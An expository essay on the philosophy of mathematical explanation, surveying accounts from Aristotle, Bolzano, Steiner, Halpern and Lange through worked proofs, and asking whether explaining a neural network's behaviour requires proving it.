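# Mathematical explanation, coincidence and plausible reasoning, and whether explaining a neural network differs from proving facts about it

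## Proofs that explain and proofs that only verify

In the philosophy of mathematics, the study of mathematical explanation asks what it takes to account for a mathematical fact, rather than only establish it. Many mathematicians think that some proofs show why a theorem is true, while other equally correct proofs of the same theorem show only that it is true. Philosophers call the first kind explanatory proofs. The distinction dates back to Aristotle, and researchers have recently begun to use it in artificial intelligence, where people who want to explain what a neural network does have to decide whether proving something about the network would count as explaining it.

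A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A proof is an argument that starts from axioms (statements accepted without proof) or earlier theorems and reaches the new statement by steps that cannot lead from true statements to a false one. Testing a formula on the first million numbers does not prove it for all numbers, because it might fail on the next one. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof includes every step. It is a finite list of lines in a fixed symbolic language, and each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few stated rules. A computer can therefore check it without understanding the subject.

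One piece of mathematics can explain another. D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* gives the example of Galois's work in algebra, which explains why equations of the fifth degree have no general solution formula like the one for quadratics. Mathematics may also explain physical facts. For example, nobody can divide 23 strawberries equally among three friends, because 3 does not divide 23. This second kind of explanation raises separate problems about causes and the physical world, and it can be set aside here.

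### One theorem proved twice

Add up the odd numbers from 1 and the running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. All of them are perfect squares. Since the nth odd number is 2n − 1, the theorem behind the pattern is that for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n².

One way to prove it is by mathematical induction. This method shows that a statement holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for a number n, it also holds for n + 1. The statement therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every positive whole number.

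For n = 1 the sum is just 1, which is 1². Now suppose the theorem holds for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1. Adding it to both sides gives

1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) + (2n + 1) = n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²,

which is the theorem for n + 1. That completes the proof.

Nothing is wrong with this. But D'Alessandro complains that shuffling the symbols until they take the right form gives no clue as to why sums of odd numbers should have anything to do with squares. Steiner (1999), in *Sum of the first n positive integers*, makes a related point about inductions in elementary number theory: one usually has to have discovered the theorem already before one can prove it that way. In the proof above, n² had to be on the page from the start. The induction confirms a good guess and would have been no help in making it. (Philosophers disagree about whether inductions in general fail to explain.)

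The other proof uses dots. A single dot is a square of side 1. Adding three dots, one to the right, one below and one in the corner between them, makes a square of side 2. Five more dots make a square of side 3. In general, enlarging a square from side n − 1 to side n takes n − 1 dots along one edge, n − 1 along the other and one for the corner, for a total of 2n − 1, the nth odd number. The square of side 4 below shows each dot as the number of its layer.

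```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

There is one 1, and there are three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s.

The second proof is arguably in part the induction again with a picture attached, since adding a border to a square is the same step as the algebra. But the picture can also be read all at once. In the finished n by n square, the dot in row i and column j belongs to the layer whose number is the larger of i and j. Layer k then has exactly 2k − 1 dots, and the layers together make up the whole square, so the sum of the first n odd numbers and n² are two counts of the same dots. People think the second proof makes it unsurprising that adding up the odd numbers gives squares, because it shows that they are the sizes of the borders by which a square grows.

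Both arguments can be turned into formal proofs that a proof-checking program would accept. So if one explains and the other does not, the difference cannot lie in correctness or certainty. The difference still seems to matter to mathematicians, who keep publishing new proofs of old results. The number theorist Fernando Gouvêa, whom D'Alessandro quotes, says they do this because they already know that the theorem is true and want to understand why.

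### From Aristotle to Bolzano

Aristotle drew the distinction in *Posterior Analytics* with an example from astronomy. Planets do not twinkle, and what does not twinkle is near, so planets are near. The deduction is sound, but it yields only the fact, because planets are not near because they do not twinkle. The reverse deduction, from their nearness to their not twinkling, gives the reason why. The traditional names are demonstration "of the fact" and demonstration "of the reasoned fact". In the fifth century the philosopher Proclus used the contrast against one of Euclid's proofs, and his commentary later fed a long Renaissance dispute over whether mathematical proofs ever give causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) dates that dispute from a challenge by Alessandro Piccolomini in 1547. Bernard Bolzano, a priest and mathematician in Prague, revived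 the distinction in the early nineteenth century. He credited it to Aristotle and complained that the logicians of his day had largely forgotten it, as Archer documents in *Bolzano's Revival of the Classical Model of Science*.

Proclus criticized Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Euclid extends one side past a corner and uses a parallel line to show that the resulting exterior angle equals the sum of the interior angles at the other two corners. Adding the remaining interior angle makes a straight line, or two right angles. Proclus objected that a triangle has this angle sum whether or not anyone extends a side, so the exterior angle can only be a sign of the fact and not its cause. In *The Commentaries of Proclus on the First Book of Euclid's Elements*, he also describes a way to see the theorem without the exterior angle. Two upright lines at the ends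 of a base make two right angles with it. If they are tilted towards each other until they meet, the angle at the top gains whatever the base angles lose. To make this a proof, one still has to show that the loss and gain are equal, which again takes parallel lines.

Bolzano went further and made a theory of the distinction. He held that truths stand in an objective order, in which some are the grounds of others. In his standard example, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Bolzano*, one can deduce that summer is warmer from the fact that thermometers stand higher then, but the warmth is the ground of the higher readings. He applied the idea to a theorem that looks too obvious to need proof, that a continuous function which is negative at one point and positive at another must be zero somewhere between. The usual argument was that a continuous curve running from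 below a line to above it has to cross the line. Bolzano objected that a truth about quantities of every kind cannot be grounded in a truth about space. His own proof of 1817 used no geometry, and Russ (1981), in *The mathematical works of Bernard Bolzano published between 1804 and 1817*, quotes his claim that it was "not a mere confirmation, but the objective justification" of the theorem.

The dots also look suspect by Bolzano's standard, because they bring spatial arrangement into a theorem of arithmetic (one can meet the objection by speaking of pairs of numbers instead). The proof that makes a theorem easy to see need not be the one that gives its ground, and people who agree that some proofs explain may still disagree about which ones. Bolzano also did little to show that his objective order exists. Russ finds almost no argument for it in the early work, and in 1837 Bolzano remarked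 that the agreement of so many earlier thinkers had strengthened his belief in it.

### A network's behaviour is a mathematical statement

A neural network is a function built from many small arithmetic steps. It takes in numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats this until it reaches an output. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The trained network is a mathematical function like any other, except that the largest networks have a great many coefficients.

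A claim about what such a network outputs, on a stated set of inputs or on average over a stated distribution of inputs, is therefore a mathematical statement. We call such a claim a network behaviour. For example, "The network answers at least 95 of these 100 questions correctly" is a network behaviour, provided someone has fixed what counts as a correct answer. Someone would have to turn "The network is honest" into a condition on outputs before it counted as one.

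A very small network is enough to show what this means. It has two inputs, x and y, and computes

f(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks. ReLU(t) is t if t is positive, and 0 otherwise. If x is 7 and y is 3, the difference x − y is 4, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the network outputs 3 + 4 = 7. If x is 3 and y is 7, the difference is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, and the network again outputs 7.

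**Claim A.** For all integers x and y from 0 to 99, f(x, y) is at least as large as both x and y.

A computer can quickly check all 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of inputs. Once every pair has passed, the list of results is a complete proof of Claim A, since it covers every case. But a person could read all 10,000 lines and still have no idea why none of the pairs failed. D'Alessandro compares such arguments to answering "Why do metals conduct electricity?" by saying that gold does, silver does, and copper does.

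The other proof takes two lines:

- ReLU(t) is at least 0 for every t, so f(x, y) is at least y + 0, which is y.
- ReLU(t) is at least t for every t, so f(x, y) is at least y + (x − y), which is x.

These lines don't depend on the inputs being integers or stopping at 99, so they prove the claim for all real numbers. They use only two properties of ReLU, that its value at t is at least 0 and at least t. If ReLU is replaced with the absolute value, the network computes a different function, and inputs of 3 and 7 now give 11. But the absolute value also has both properties, so the same two lines still prove Claim A. Anyone relying on the list would have to run all 10,000 checks again.

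Most people will feel that the two lines explain Claim A and that the list does not. But this example is less clear-cut than the one about odd numbers, where both proofs were short and covered every n. Here the proof that seems to explain is also far shorter and far more general, so one could suspect that saying it "explains" is only a way of praising it for being short and general.

Neither kind of proof is practical for a large network. If a language model reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs only ten units long. That is too many to check one by one, and nobody knows how to write a short proof that covers them all. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have concluded that an explanation of such a network should not have to be a proof. They propose heuristic arguments, which use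 stated structure to produce an estimate rather than a certain conclusion.

Whether that makes sense depends on what an explanation is. In the examples so far, the explanation was a proof, or close to one. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* points out that mathematicians also say that theories, diagrams and particular facts explain things, although these may explain only because there is a proof behind them. If every explanation is a special kind of proof, then nobody can explain what a large network does without proving that it does it. If some explanations are not proofs, it might be possible to explain a network's behavior without being able to prove it, but those explanations would need their own standard of success, since they could not be tested with a proof checker.

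## Explanation as dependence between mathematical facts

Bolzano thought that some truths are the grounds of others. If he was right, a proof could explain a theorem by starting from the facts on which the theorem depends. Externalist (or ontic) accounts like this one hold that explanations track an objective dependence between mathematical facts, whether or not anyone understands it. Internalist (or epistemic) accounts instead define explanation by its effect on someone's knowledge or understanding.

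Outside mathematics, the dependence is usually causal. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow because the pole causes the shadow, and we can test this by shortening the pole and checking whether the shadow shortens too. Nobody can change a mathematical fact to see what else changes, so externalists have to say what dependence between mathematical facts consists in, and how to tell whether a proof follows it.

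### Steiner and the square root of 2

The philosopher Mark Steiner gave the best-known answer in his 1978 paper *Mathematical Explanation*. He based it on what he called characterizing properties, each of which picks out a single object or structure from a family of similar ones. He started from the old idea that we explain a thing's behavior by deducing it from the thing's nature, or essence. But a number has all its mathematical properties necessarily, so asking which are essential does not narrow them down. Steiner therefore used characterizing properties in place of essences. He also considered and rejected the ideas that explanatory proofs are the more general ones, the ones that people can picture, or the ones that could have led to the theorem's discovery.

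On Steiner's account, an explanatory proof must use a characterizing property of something the theorem mentions, and must make it evident that the result depends on this property. If we replace the object with another member of its family, the theorem should fail, and we should be able to see how it changes. Steiner called it "deforming" the proof when we vary the object but keep the proof's idea the same. Each deformation proves a related theorem.

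One of his examples is the theorem that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* (Hafner and Mancosu, 2005) sets out this example in detail. The proof relies on the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. Squaring a number doubles the exponent of each prime, so the exponents in a square are always even (counting 0 as even). For example, 12 is 2² × 3, and 12² is 2⁴ × 3².

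Suppose that √2 were a fraction a/b. Then a² = 2b². Since a² and b² are squares, the exponent of 2 in each of their prime factorizations is even. The extra factor of 2 makes the exponent in 2b² odd. But a² and 2b² are equal, and the exponent of 2 in a number cannot be both even and odd, so √2 is not a fraction.

Now replace the 2 with other numbers.

| n | Prime factorization | Is some exponent odd? | √n |
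|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | irrational |
| 3 | 3 | yes | irrational |
| 4 | 2² | no | 2 |
| 12 | 2² × 3 | yes, that of 3 | irrational |
| 36 | 2² × 3² | no | 6 |

With 3, the same argument works using the prime 3. With 12, the exponent of 2 gives no contradiction, but the exponent of 3 does. With 4, the proof fails. The exponent of 2 in 4b² is two more than an even number, which is still even, and a² = 4b² is solved by a = 2 and b = 1. In general, the argument works if some prime has an odd exponent in n. If none does, n is a perfect square. So the square root of a whole number is either a whole number or irrational. For cube roots, the exponents have to be multiples of 3 instead of even, so the cube root of 4 is irrational, and the proof fails for 8.

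Steiner's account is most convincing here. The proof fails in exactly the cases where the theorem is false, which is a good reason to think the proof shows what the irrationality of √2 depends on.

"Family" clearly means the whole numbers in this example, but Steiner never defined the word. He also never defined what it is for a theorem to mention something, which causes trouble over proofs by induction. He discussed the theorem that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. One way to prove it is to write the sum forwards, write it again backwards underneath, and add up the columns. There are n columns and each adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Steiner held that this proof explains the theorem because it uses the symmetry of the sum. He argued that the proof by induction does not explain it, because induction characterizes the set of all natural numbers and the theorem does not mention that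 set.

Hafner and Mancosu reply that the theorem does mention the set when written as "for all x in the set of natural numbers". They then deform the inductive proof, as Steiner requires. Inductions that go up in steps of 2 or 3 give formulas for 2 + 4 + 6 + … and 3 + 6 + 9 + …, and similar ones cover every sequence of whole numbers with equal steps. So the account admits the proofs that Steiner most wanted to exclude.

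Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, gives a better reason for excluding inductive proofs. Someone who understands the column proof can find the sum of the first n odd numbers without knowing the answer in advance. Each column now adds up to 2n, so the n columns total 2n², and half of that is n². The induction doesn't help them find the answer. Hafner and Mancosu's deformations partly support this. For the odd numbers, their pattern at first gives a formula that never produces a whole number, so they add 1 to the numerator before proving the result. But they point out that proving the formulas for all numbers and for even numbers first avoids this trial and error.

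### A test that works for any sequence

Other critics looked for proofs that Steiner's account gets wrong. Michael Resnik and David Kushner, who doubt that there is an objective distinction between explanatory and non-explanatory proofs, offered a proof that meets his conditions but that Steiner does not accept as explanatory. They also offered proofs that seem explanatory but apparently fail the conditions. One is a proof of the theorem about continuous functions that Bolzano worked on. They found it hard to see how anyone could understand that proof and still ask why the theorem is true. Hafner and Mancosu thought this argument was too weak because it rests only on the critics' own impression. They wanted a case in which a working mathematician set out to explain something that other mathematicians found puzzling, and they found one in the theory of infinite series.

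An infinite series such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … converges if its running totals approach a finite number, which in this case is 1. Mathematicians often test a series by comparing it with one that they already understand. In 1835 Ernst Kummer proved a test that seemed to need no such comparison. Take a series of positive terms a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and choose any sequence of positive numbers B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. If the quantity

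Bₙ × (aₙ / aₙ₊₁) − Bₙ₊₁

approaches a limit greater than 0 as n grows, then the series converges. In the usual convergence tests of this form, the Bs are the reciprocals of the terms of some convergent series. It is strange that any other positive numbers should do just as well.

Otto Stolz found a very short proof in 1885. From some point on, the quantity stays above a fixed positive number r. Multiplying by aₙ₊₁ shows that Bₙaₙ − Bₙ₊₁aₙ₊₁ is at least r × aₙ₊₁. When we add these inequalities, the left side reduces to the first product minus the last, which is at most the first product. The partial sums of the series are therefore bounded, and since its terms are positive, it converges.

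Alfred Pringsheim, writing in 1916, thought that this only confirmed the test after the fact. His own proof has two cases, depending on whether the series 1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + … converges. If it converges, the Bs were already an ordinary choice. If it does not, some algebra turns them into another sequence that comes from a convergent series and passes the usual test. Every choice of Bs therefore leads back to the usual test, and Pringsheim called this "the true reason" why the choice does not matter.

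Hafner and Mancosu argue that Steiner cannot accept this as an explanation. His account requires a property that singles out the sequence of Bs from others, and an arbitrary sequence has no such property. Pringsheim's proof does use the fact that the series of reciprocals either converges or diverges, but that is true of every sequence of positive numbers, just as every whole number is either even or odd.

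This counterexample relies on Pringsheim's judgement, which not all mathematicians shared. Hafner and Mancosu themselves quote Konrad Knopp, who wrote that Stolz's proof was the first to make the test fully intelligible. Pringsheim's proof is also disjunctive, meaning that it splits the claim into cases and settles each separately, and people often cite proofs of this form as examples of proofs that do not explain. But Steiner's account is in difficulty whichever proof one prefers, because Stolz's proof does not use a characterizing property of the Bs either.

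Gijsbers replies that there is a property to vary, since the Bs must be positive from some point on, which rules out a sequence such as 1, −1, 1, −1. This is correct, but both Stolz's and Pringsheim's proofs need positive numbers, so the requirement cannot account for a difference between them. The reply also does not address Pringsheim's question, which was why the Bs need not come from a convergent series. Nobody was puzzled that they had to be positive. Molinini (2012) gives another counterexample of the same type, a proof from 1750 that Leonhard Euler regarded as explanatory and that Steiner's account cannot accommodate.

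### Explaining with two proofs

In *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (2002), Weber and Verhoeven find a different fault in Steiner. A reader can't learn what happens with 4 from a single proof about 2. They conclude that proofs explain in pairs, because the first proof seems to explain something only after the reader has worked out the second case.

Their example starts from the law of cosines. If a triangle has sides a, b and c, and C is the angle opposite c, then c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos C. If C is 90°, its cosine is 0, which leaves the Pythagorean theorem, c² = a² + b². If C is obtuse, its cosine is negative, so c² is larger than a² + b². Together, these two proofs explain why right-angled triangles satisfy the equation and obtuse triangles do not. To count as an explanation, a pair of proofs must use the same background theorems and the same rules of logic, and each proof must use a defining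 property of its own class of objects that the other class lacks. A second pair of proofs, which compares the areas of similar triangles, also meets these conditions. Combining one proof from each pair would not, because the two proofs would start from different theorems.

This makes Steiner's idea of deformation much more precise, but also narrower, because such pairs only answer questions about why one class differs from another. A worse problem is that Weber and Verhoeven's conditions don't rule out explaining a theorem by one of its own consequences, whereas an account of dependence has to say which fact depends on which. Wilhelm, in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, uses the same derivation from the law of cosines as an example of a proof that explains less well than Euclid's. One possible reason is that textbooks often prove the law of cosines using the Pythagorean theorem, so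 the derivation may be explaining the theorem by one of its consequences.

### Supposing that a mathematical truth is false

The philosopher James Woodward has an influential theory of causal explanation on which to explain something is to show how it would have been different if other things had been different. Several philosophers have tried to extend this to mathematics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the idea, whether a mathematical fact F explains another fact G turns on two conditionals:

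1. If F had failed, G would have failed too.
2. If G had failed, F would have failed too.

The first must be true, so that G depends on F, and the second must be false, so that F does not depend on G.

It is unclear what either conditional means when F and G are theorems. On the standard view, a conditional of this kind is true if, among the possible situations where F fails, G also fails in those most like ours. Mathematical truths are necessary, so F fails in no possible situation, and philosophers who hold the standard view count such a conditional as trivially true. Then both conditionals are true, and no mathematical fact explains any other.

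One solution is to admit impossible worlds, which are imagined situations where some necessary truth fails. Another is to use structural equations, a tool from the study of causes. Each fact has a variable whose value is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't, and an equation makes the value of G depend on that of F. One then sets F to 0 and works out G. Setting G to 0 doesn't change F, because no equation leads from G back to F. The second conditional is therefore false, as it should be, but only because whoever wrote the equations had already decided that G depends on F.

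In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2016), Baron, Colyvan and Ripley first used structural equations for mathematical explanations of physical facts. For example, some cicadas emerge only every 13 years, possibly because a prime number of years helps them avoid predators. They argue that if 13 had had factors other than 1 and itself, a 13-year cycle would not have had this advantage. In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020), they extended the approach to explanations of one mathematical fact by another.

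Tump (2021), in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, objects that such a supposition changes the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. If 13 were 3 × 4, for example, then either 13 would be the same number as 12, or multiplication would no longer be the operation we learned. It is hard to say which we should imagine, or why we would learn anything about 13 by imagining it.

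Gijsbers, like Steiner, avoids impossible suppositions by looking at other objects, such as 3 or 4, instead of asking what would have happened if 2 had a different factorization. On his account, an explanation needs a proof recipe, a general method that derives one feature of an object from another. The column proof uses such a recipe. If the first and last terms of a sequence add up to some number S, and so do the second and the second to last, and so on, then n terms add up to nS/2. The recipe must also cover at least one object for which both features are different. So being prime doesn't explain why 17 is divisible by 1, since numbers that aren't prime are also divisible by 1.

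But the recipe alone does not determine which fact explains which. A set is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. Georg Cantor showed that the set of all pairs of natural numbers is countable by putting the pairs in a single list. Mathematicians would explain this by the fact that the natural numbers are countable and the pairs match up with them one to one. Nobody would explain the countability of the natural numbers by that of the pairs. Yet a set is countable exactly when the set of pairs of its members is, so there are valid recipes in both directions.

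Gijsbers thinks that the direction comes from definitions. Mathematicians define "countable" in terms of the natural numbers, so the natural numbers are immediately countable, while the countability of the pairs has to be proved. In his test, which he calls a quasi-intervention, one holds the definitions fixed, varies something early in the chain of definitions, and sees what has to change further down. He accepts that mathematicians could have defined countability in terms of the pairs, and that the explanation would then have gone the other way. He argues that some causal explanations depend on human practice in a similar way. Even so, this is a large concession for an externalist, because it means the direction of dependence comes from mathematicians' choices rather than from the facts.

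Two critics doubt that any version of the approach will work. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, identifies three problems that arise for conditionals with impossible suppositions but not for ordinary ones, and questions whether one can meaningfully vary the facts that do the explaining. Lange (2021), in *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, grants that such conditionals can be non-trivially true or false, but objects that they still make explanation too easy. In one of his examples, 123,321 and 123,284 differ by 37, and both are divisible by 37. If 123,284 had not been divisible by 37, then 123,321 would not have been either, but that does not explain why 123,321 is divisible by 37. One could equally well start from 123,358, which is larger by 37, or reverse the argument and "explain" the neighbours by the number between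 them. Lange concludes that counterfactual accounts miss the direction of explanation and do not show why only some proofs are explanatory.

### Halpern's causal models

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave the most exact definition of this kind in *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) and revised it in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (2025). He applies a general definition of causal explanation that he developed with Judea Pearl. That definition also uses variables and equations, but it makes explanation relative to an agent, a person who considers a number of situations possible. Some of these situations may in fact be impossible. For example, someone who has not checked whether a large number is prime can consider both answers possible, although one of them is mathematically impossible.

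A statement E, which may combine several facts, then explains G for this agent if four conditions hold:

- In every situation that the agent considers possible, making E true makes G true.
- In every such situation where E and G both hold, at least one of the facts in E is a cause of G or part of one. In the simplest case, this means that G would have failed without it.
- No part of E meets the first two conditions by itself.
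- The agent considers it possible that E and G both hold.

Halpern asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is that 4373 = 62² + 23². Another uses Fermat's theorem that an odd prime is the sum of two squares if and only if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The number 4373 is prime and equals 4 × 1093 + 1.

A person might know Fermat's theorem and see that the remainder is 1 without knowing whether 4373 is prime. They also don't know whether 4373 would be a sum of two squares if it were not prime, since 25 and 33 both leave a remainder of 1 but only 25 is a sum of two squares. For this person, "4373 is prime and leaves a remainder of 1" meets all the conditions. It guarantees the result in every situation, and a prime with remainder 3 would not have been a sum of two squares. The equation with 62 and 23 also guarantees the result, but it fails the second condition. In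 one of the situations to consider, the equation holds and 4373 is also a prime with remainder 1. Without the equation, 4373 would still be the sum of some two squares in that situation, so the equation was not the cause. Halpern counts the equation as a partial explanation at best.

This agrees with what many people would say about the two answers. Halpern's definition also provides a way to measure how good an explanation is, by assigning probabilities to the situations. But the result depends on which situations the agent considers possible, and Halpern says the equation might well be an explanation for some agents. The agent also knows Fermat's theorem from the start, so the definition shows why 4373 falls under the theorem but doesn't explain why primes of this kind are sums of two squares.

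Halpern replies to Lange that a fact can explain something only if the model has a variable for it, and that models should contain what is salient to the agent. Normally nobody is thinking about 123,284. But if people had just been discussing that number and its divisibility by 37, Halpern would find it reasonable to accept this fact as explaining why its neighbour is divisible by 37. An externalist must reject this, because what people have just been discussing does not change which facts depend on which.

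### Mechanisms and more abstract objects

Joachim Frans and Erik Weber borrow a different idea from the philosophy of science. Biologists often explain what a system does by describing its mechanism, the parts and activities whose organization produces the result. Frans and Weber argue that some proofs, especially in geometry, explain theorems in a similar way. Such a proof has to identify the parts of a figure that make a difference to whether the theorem holds, which we find by imagining changes to the figure.

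Their main example, which D'Alessandro describes, is the butterfly theorem. Let M be the midpoint of a chord PQ of a circle, and let AB and CD be two other chords through M, with A and C on the same side of PQ. The chords AD and CB cross PQ at X and Y, and the theorem is that M is also the midpoint of XY. Together, AB, CD, AD and CB look like the edges of a butterfly's wings.

A key step in the proof is that the triangles ADM and CBM are similar, meaning that they have the same angles. Deforming ADM so that the triangles are no longer similar breaks this step, but tilting the chord PQ does not. So the theorem depends on the similarity and not on the angle of PQ. A failed step shows only that this proof no longer works, and another might still succeed, but in this case the theorem fails too. If A slides along the line AB until it is off the circle, X moves and Y stays where it was, so M is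 no longer halfway between them.

Gijsbers complains that Frans and Weber say too little about what stays fixed in an imaginary change. An equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 has an area of √3/4. If one side becomes 2 and the angles stay the same, the other sides also become 2 and the area becomes √3. If one side becomes 2 and the other sides stay at 1, the triangle collapses into a line and has no area. Someone has to decide which of these changes is relevant before the test can give a result.

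D'Alessandro notes that the approach fits Proclus's criticism of Euclid. Making the exterior angle of a triangle larger or smaller would not change the sum of the interior angles, so the exterior angle is not part of the mechanism. But this test would also rule out the interior angles, since any of them can be made larger or smaller while the sum remains two right angles. If a theorem holds for every triangle, changing one triangle into another will not show what the theorem depends on. One would have to change something more general, such as the flatness of the plane, since the angles of a triangle on a sphere have a greater sum. D'Alessandro thinks the approach suits geometry, where the parts of figures are easy to move in the imagination, and that it remains open how far it extends to other fields.

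Christopher Pincock's account concerns proofs that explain a theorem by bringing in objects more abstract than the ones it is about, as when Galois theory accounts for facts about equations. Pincock holds that the more concrete objects depend on the more abstract ones, a relation he calls abstract dependence. He intends it to play the role in mathematical explanation that causes play in other explanations, and it does not require imagining changes. A proof explains in this way only if it shows how the result follows from facts about more abstract objects. A good deal of modern mathematics may fit this description, but the proof about √2 does not seem to, because it uses only the factors of whole numbers. Abstract dependence can therefore be at most one of the ways in which proofs explain.

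### Formal measures

Wilhelm thinks it would be easier to say first what makes one proof explain better than another, instead of starting, as philosophers have, by separating the proofs that explain from those that do not. He compares proofs of the same theorem from the same premises, written out in full in formal logic. The better explanation is the proof that better balances simplicity and depth. A proof is simpler if it has fewer and shorter lines and uses fewer non-logical symbols. It is deeper if the facts in it reveal more about the structures involved. For example, a fact about how the primes are distributed is deeper than a fact about one prime. If each proof is given a score between 0 and 1, those above some threshold can be called explanatory.

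Wilhelm also considers the factorization proof for √2. It can be written as a proof by contradiction, which assumes that √2 is a fraction, or as a direct proof, which shows that for any whole numbers p and q, p² and 2q² have different exponents of 2. His direct version has seven lines and the proof by contradiction has eight, so the direct version is slightly simpler. This fits a common view, already found in Proclus, that proofs by contradiction do not show why something is true, but one extra line probably doesn't account for much of that view. Wilhelm also argues that direct proofs tend to be deeper, because each line states something true of the structure, whereas a proof by contradiction works through the consequences of a false assumption.

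Francesca Poggiolesi also works with formalized proofs. In her account, a proof explains a theorem if the concepts become more complex on the way from the assumptions to the theorem. This gives explanation a direction, from simpler truths to more complex ones, without requiring us to suppose that a theorem is false. Both proposals depend on a measure, since Poggiolesi has to compare the complexity of concepts and Wilhelm has to assess depth. A computer can count the lines and symbols in a proof, but Wilhelm leaves depth undefined and relies on examples to convey it.

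## Explanation as a match with what is striking in the theorem

People usually ask why a theorem is true because something about it strikes them as odd, or too neat to be an accident. Marc Lange, who also criticizes counterfactual accounts, builds on this in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (2016). He argues that a proof explains a theorem if it derives the striking feature from a similar feature of the setup, meaning the objects and conditions the theorem starts from. He calls such striking features salient, and his main examples are symmetry, simplicity and unity. A theorem has unity when many cases turn out alike.

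His first example of symmetry comes from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. Suppose we choose a number p at random between 0 and 1, make a coin that lands heads with probability p, and toss it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, and so is the chance of any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. One can prove this by writing the chance as an integral and simplifying it until nearly everything cancels, but Zeitz thinks that this doesn't really explain the answer. He prefers to replace the tosses with 2,000 more random numbers between 0 and 1, and to count a number as heads if it is smaller than p, which happens with probability p. The number of heads then depends only on where p comes when we put all 2,001 numbers in order. Since the same process produced all of them, p is equally likely to come in any position, and so every number of heads is equally likely.

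The product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6, and this theorem is striking for its unity. Among any three such numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 × 3. In Lange's view, this proof explains the theorem because it relies on something all the triples share.

For simplicity, he uses theorems about partitions, which are ways of writing a number as a sum, ignoring the order. The number 7 has four partitions into exactly three parts and four whose largest part is 3. The two counts agree for other numbers too, and drawing each partition as rows of dots shows why.

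```
● ● ● ●
● ●
●
```

If we read the rows, this diagram gives 4 + 2 + 1, which has three parts. If we read the columns, it gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1, whose largest part is 3. Every such diagram gives one partition of each kind, so we count the same diagrams in both cases. Mathematicians can also prove theorems like this by manipulating infinite series, but Lange quotes several who think a simple matching gives a better understanding of why the theorems are true.

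On this account, if a theorem has no salient feature, there is nothing to ask for beyond a proof. Lange's example is that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 equals 4. (An integral is the area between a curve and the horizontal axis, counting any part below the axis as negative.) Anyone who asks why it equals 4 can only want the calculation. If a theorem does have a salient feature, but no proof derives that feature from anything similar, the theorem has no explanation. This is how Lange understands mathematical coincidences.

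### Why complex solutions come in pairs

Complex numbers have the form a + bi, where a and b are real numbers and i² = −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi. In 1746 Jean d'Alembert proved that if a + bi is a solution of a polynomial equation with real coefficients, then so is a − bi. For example, the solutions of z³ + 6z − 20 = 0 are 2, −1 + 3i and −1 − 3i.

One proof is a calculation. Multiplying out gives

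(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

(a − bi)(c − di) = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i

so the product of two conjugates is the conjugate of the product. The same goes for sums. Working out a polynomial takes only multiplication and addition, and a real coefficient is its own conjugate. So if we replace z with its conjugate, the value of the polynomial also changes to its conjugate. When z is a solution this value is 0, and the conjugate of 0 is 0.

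Lange calls this a brute-force proof, because it calculates everything and doesn't single out any feature as responsible for the result. He thinks the explanation is that i and −i play exactly the same role in complex arithmetic. The axioms specify only that the square of i is −1, which is also true of −i. Neither is greater or less than 0, so we can't call one of them positive. Whatever follows from the axioms must therefore stay true if we exchange i and −i throughout. For example, −1 + 3i solves z³ + 6z − 20 = 0. The equation does not contain i, so the exchange doesn't change it, and −1 − 3i must solve it too. This also shows why the coefficients have to be real. The equation z − i = 0 has the solution i but not −i, because the exchange turns it into a different equation, z + i = 0.

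According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bueno and Vivanco (2019), in *Resisting Non-causal Explanations*, find it unclear why the feature that Lange picks out in this example is a symmetry at all, and suggest that the proof depends on some feature of the structure of the complex numbers. But mathematicians normally call a change a symmetry of a structure if it preserves the structure, and exchanging i and −i preserves addition, multiplication and every real number. A worse problem for Lange is that the calculation proves exactly this. Its two steps show that the exchange preserves products and sums, which is what it means to preserve arithmetic. So the brute-force proof relies on the same symmetry but leaves it implicit.

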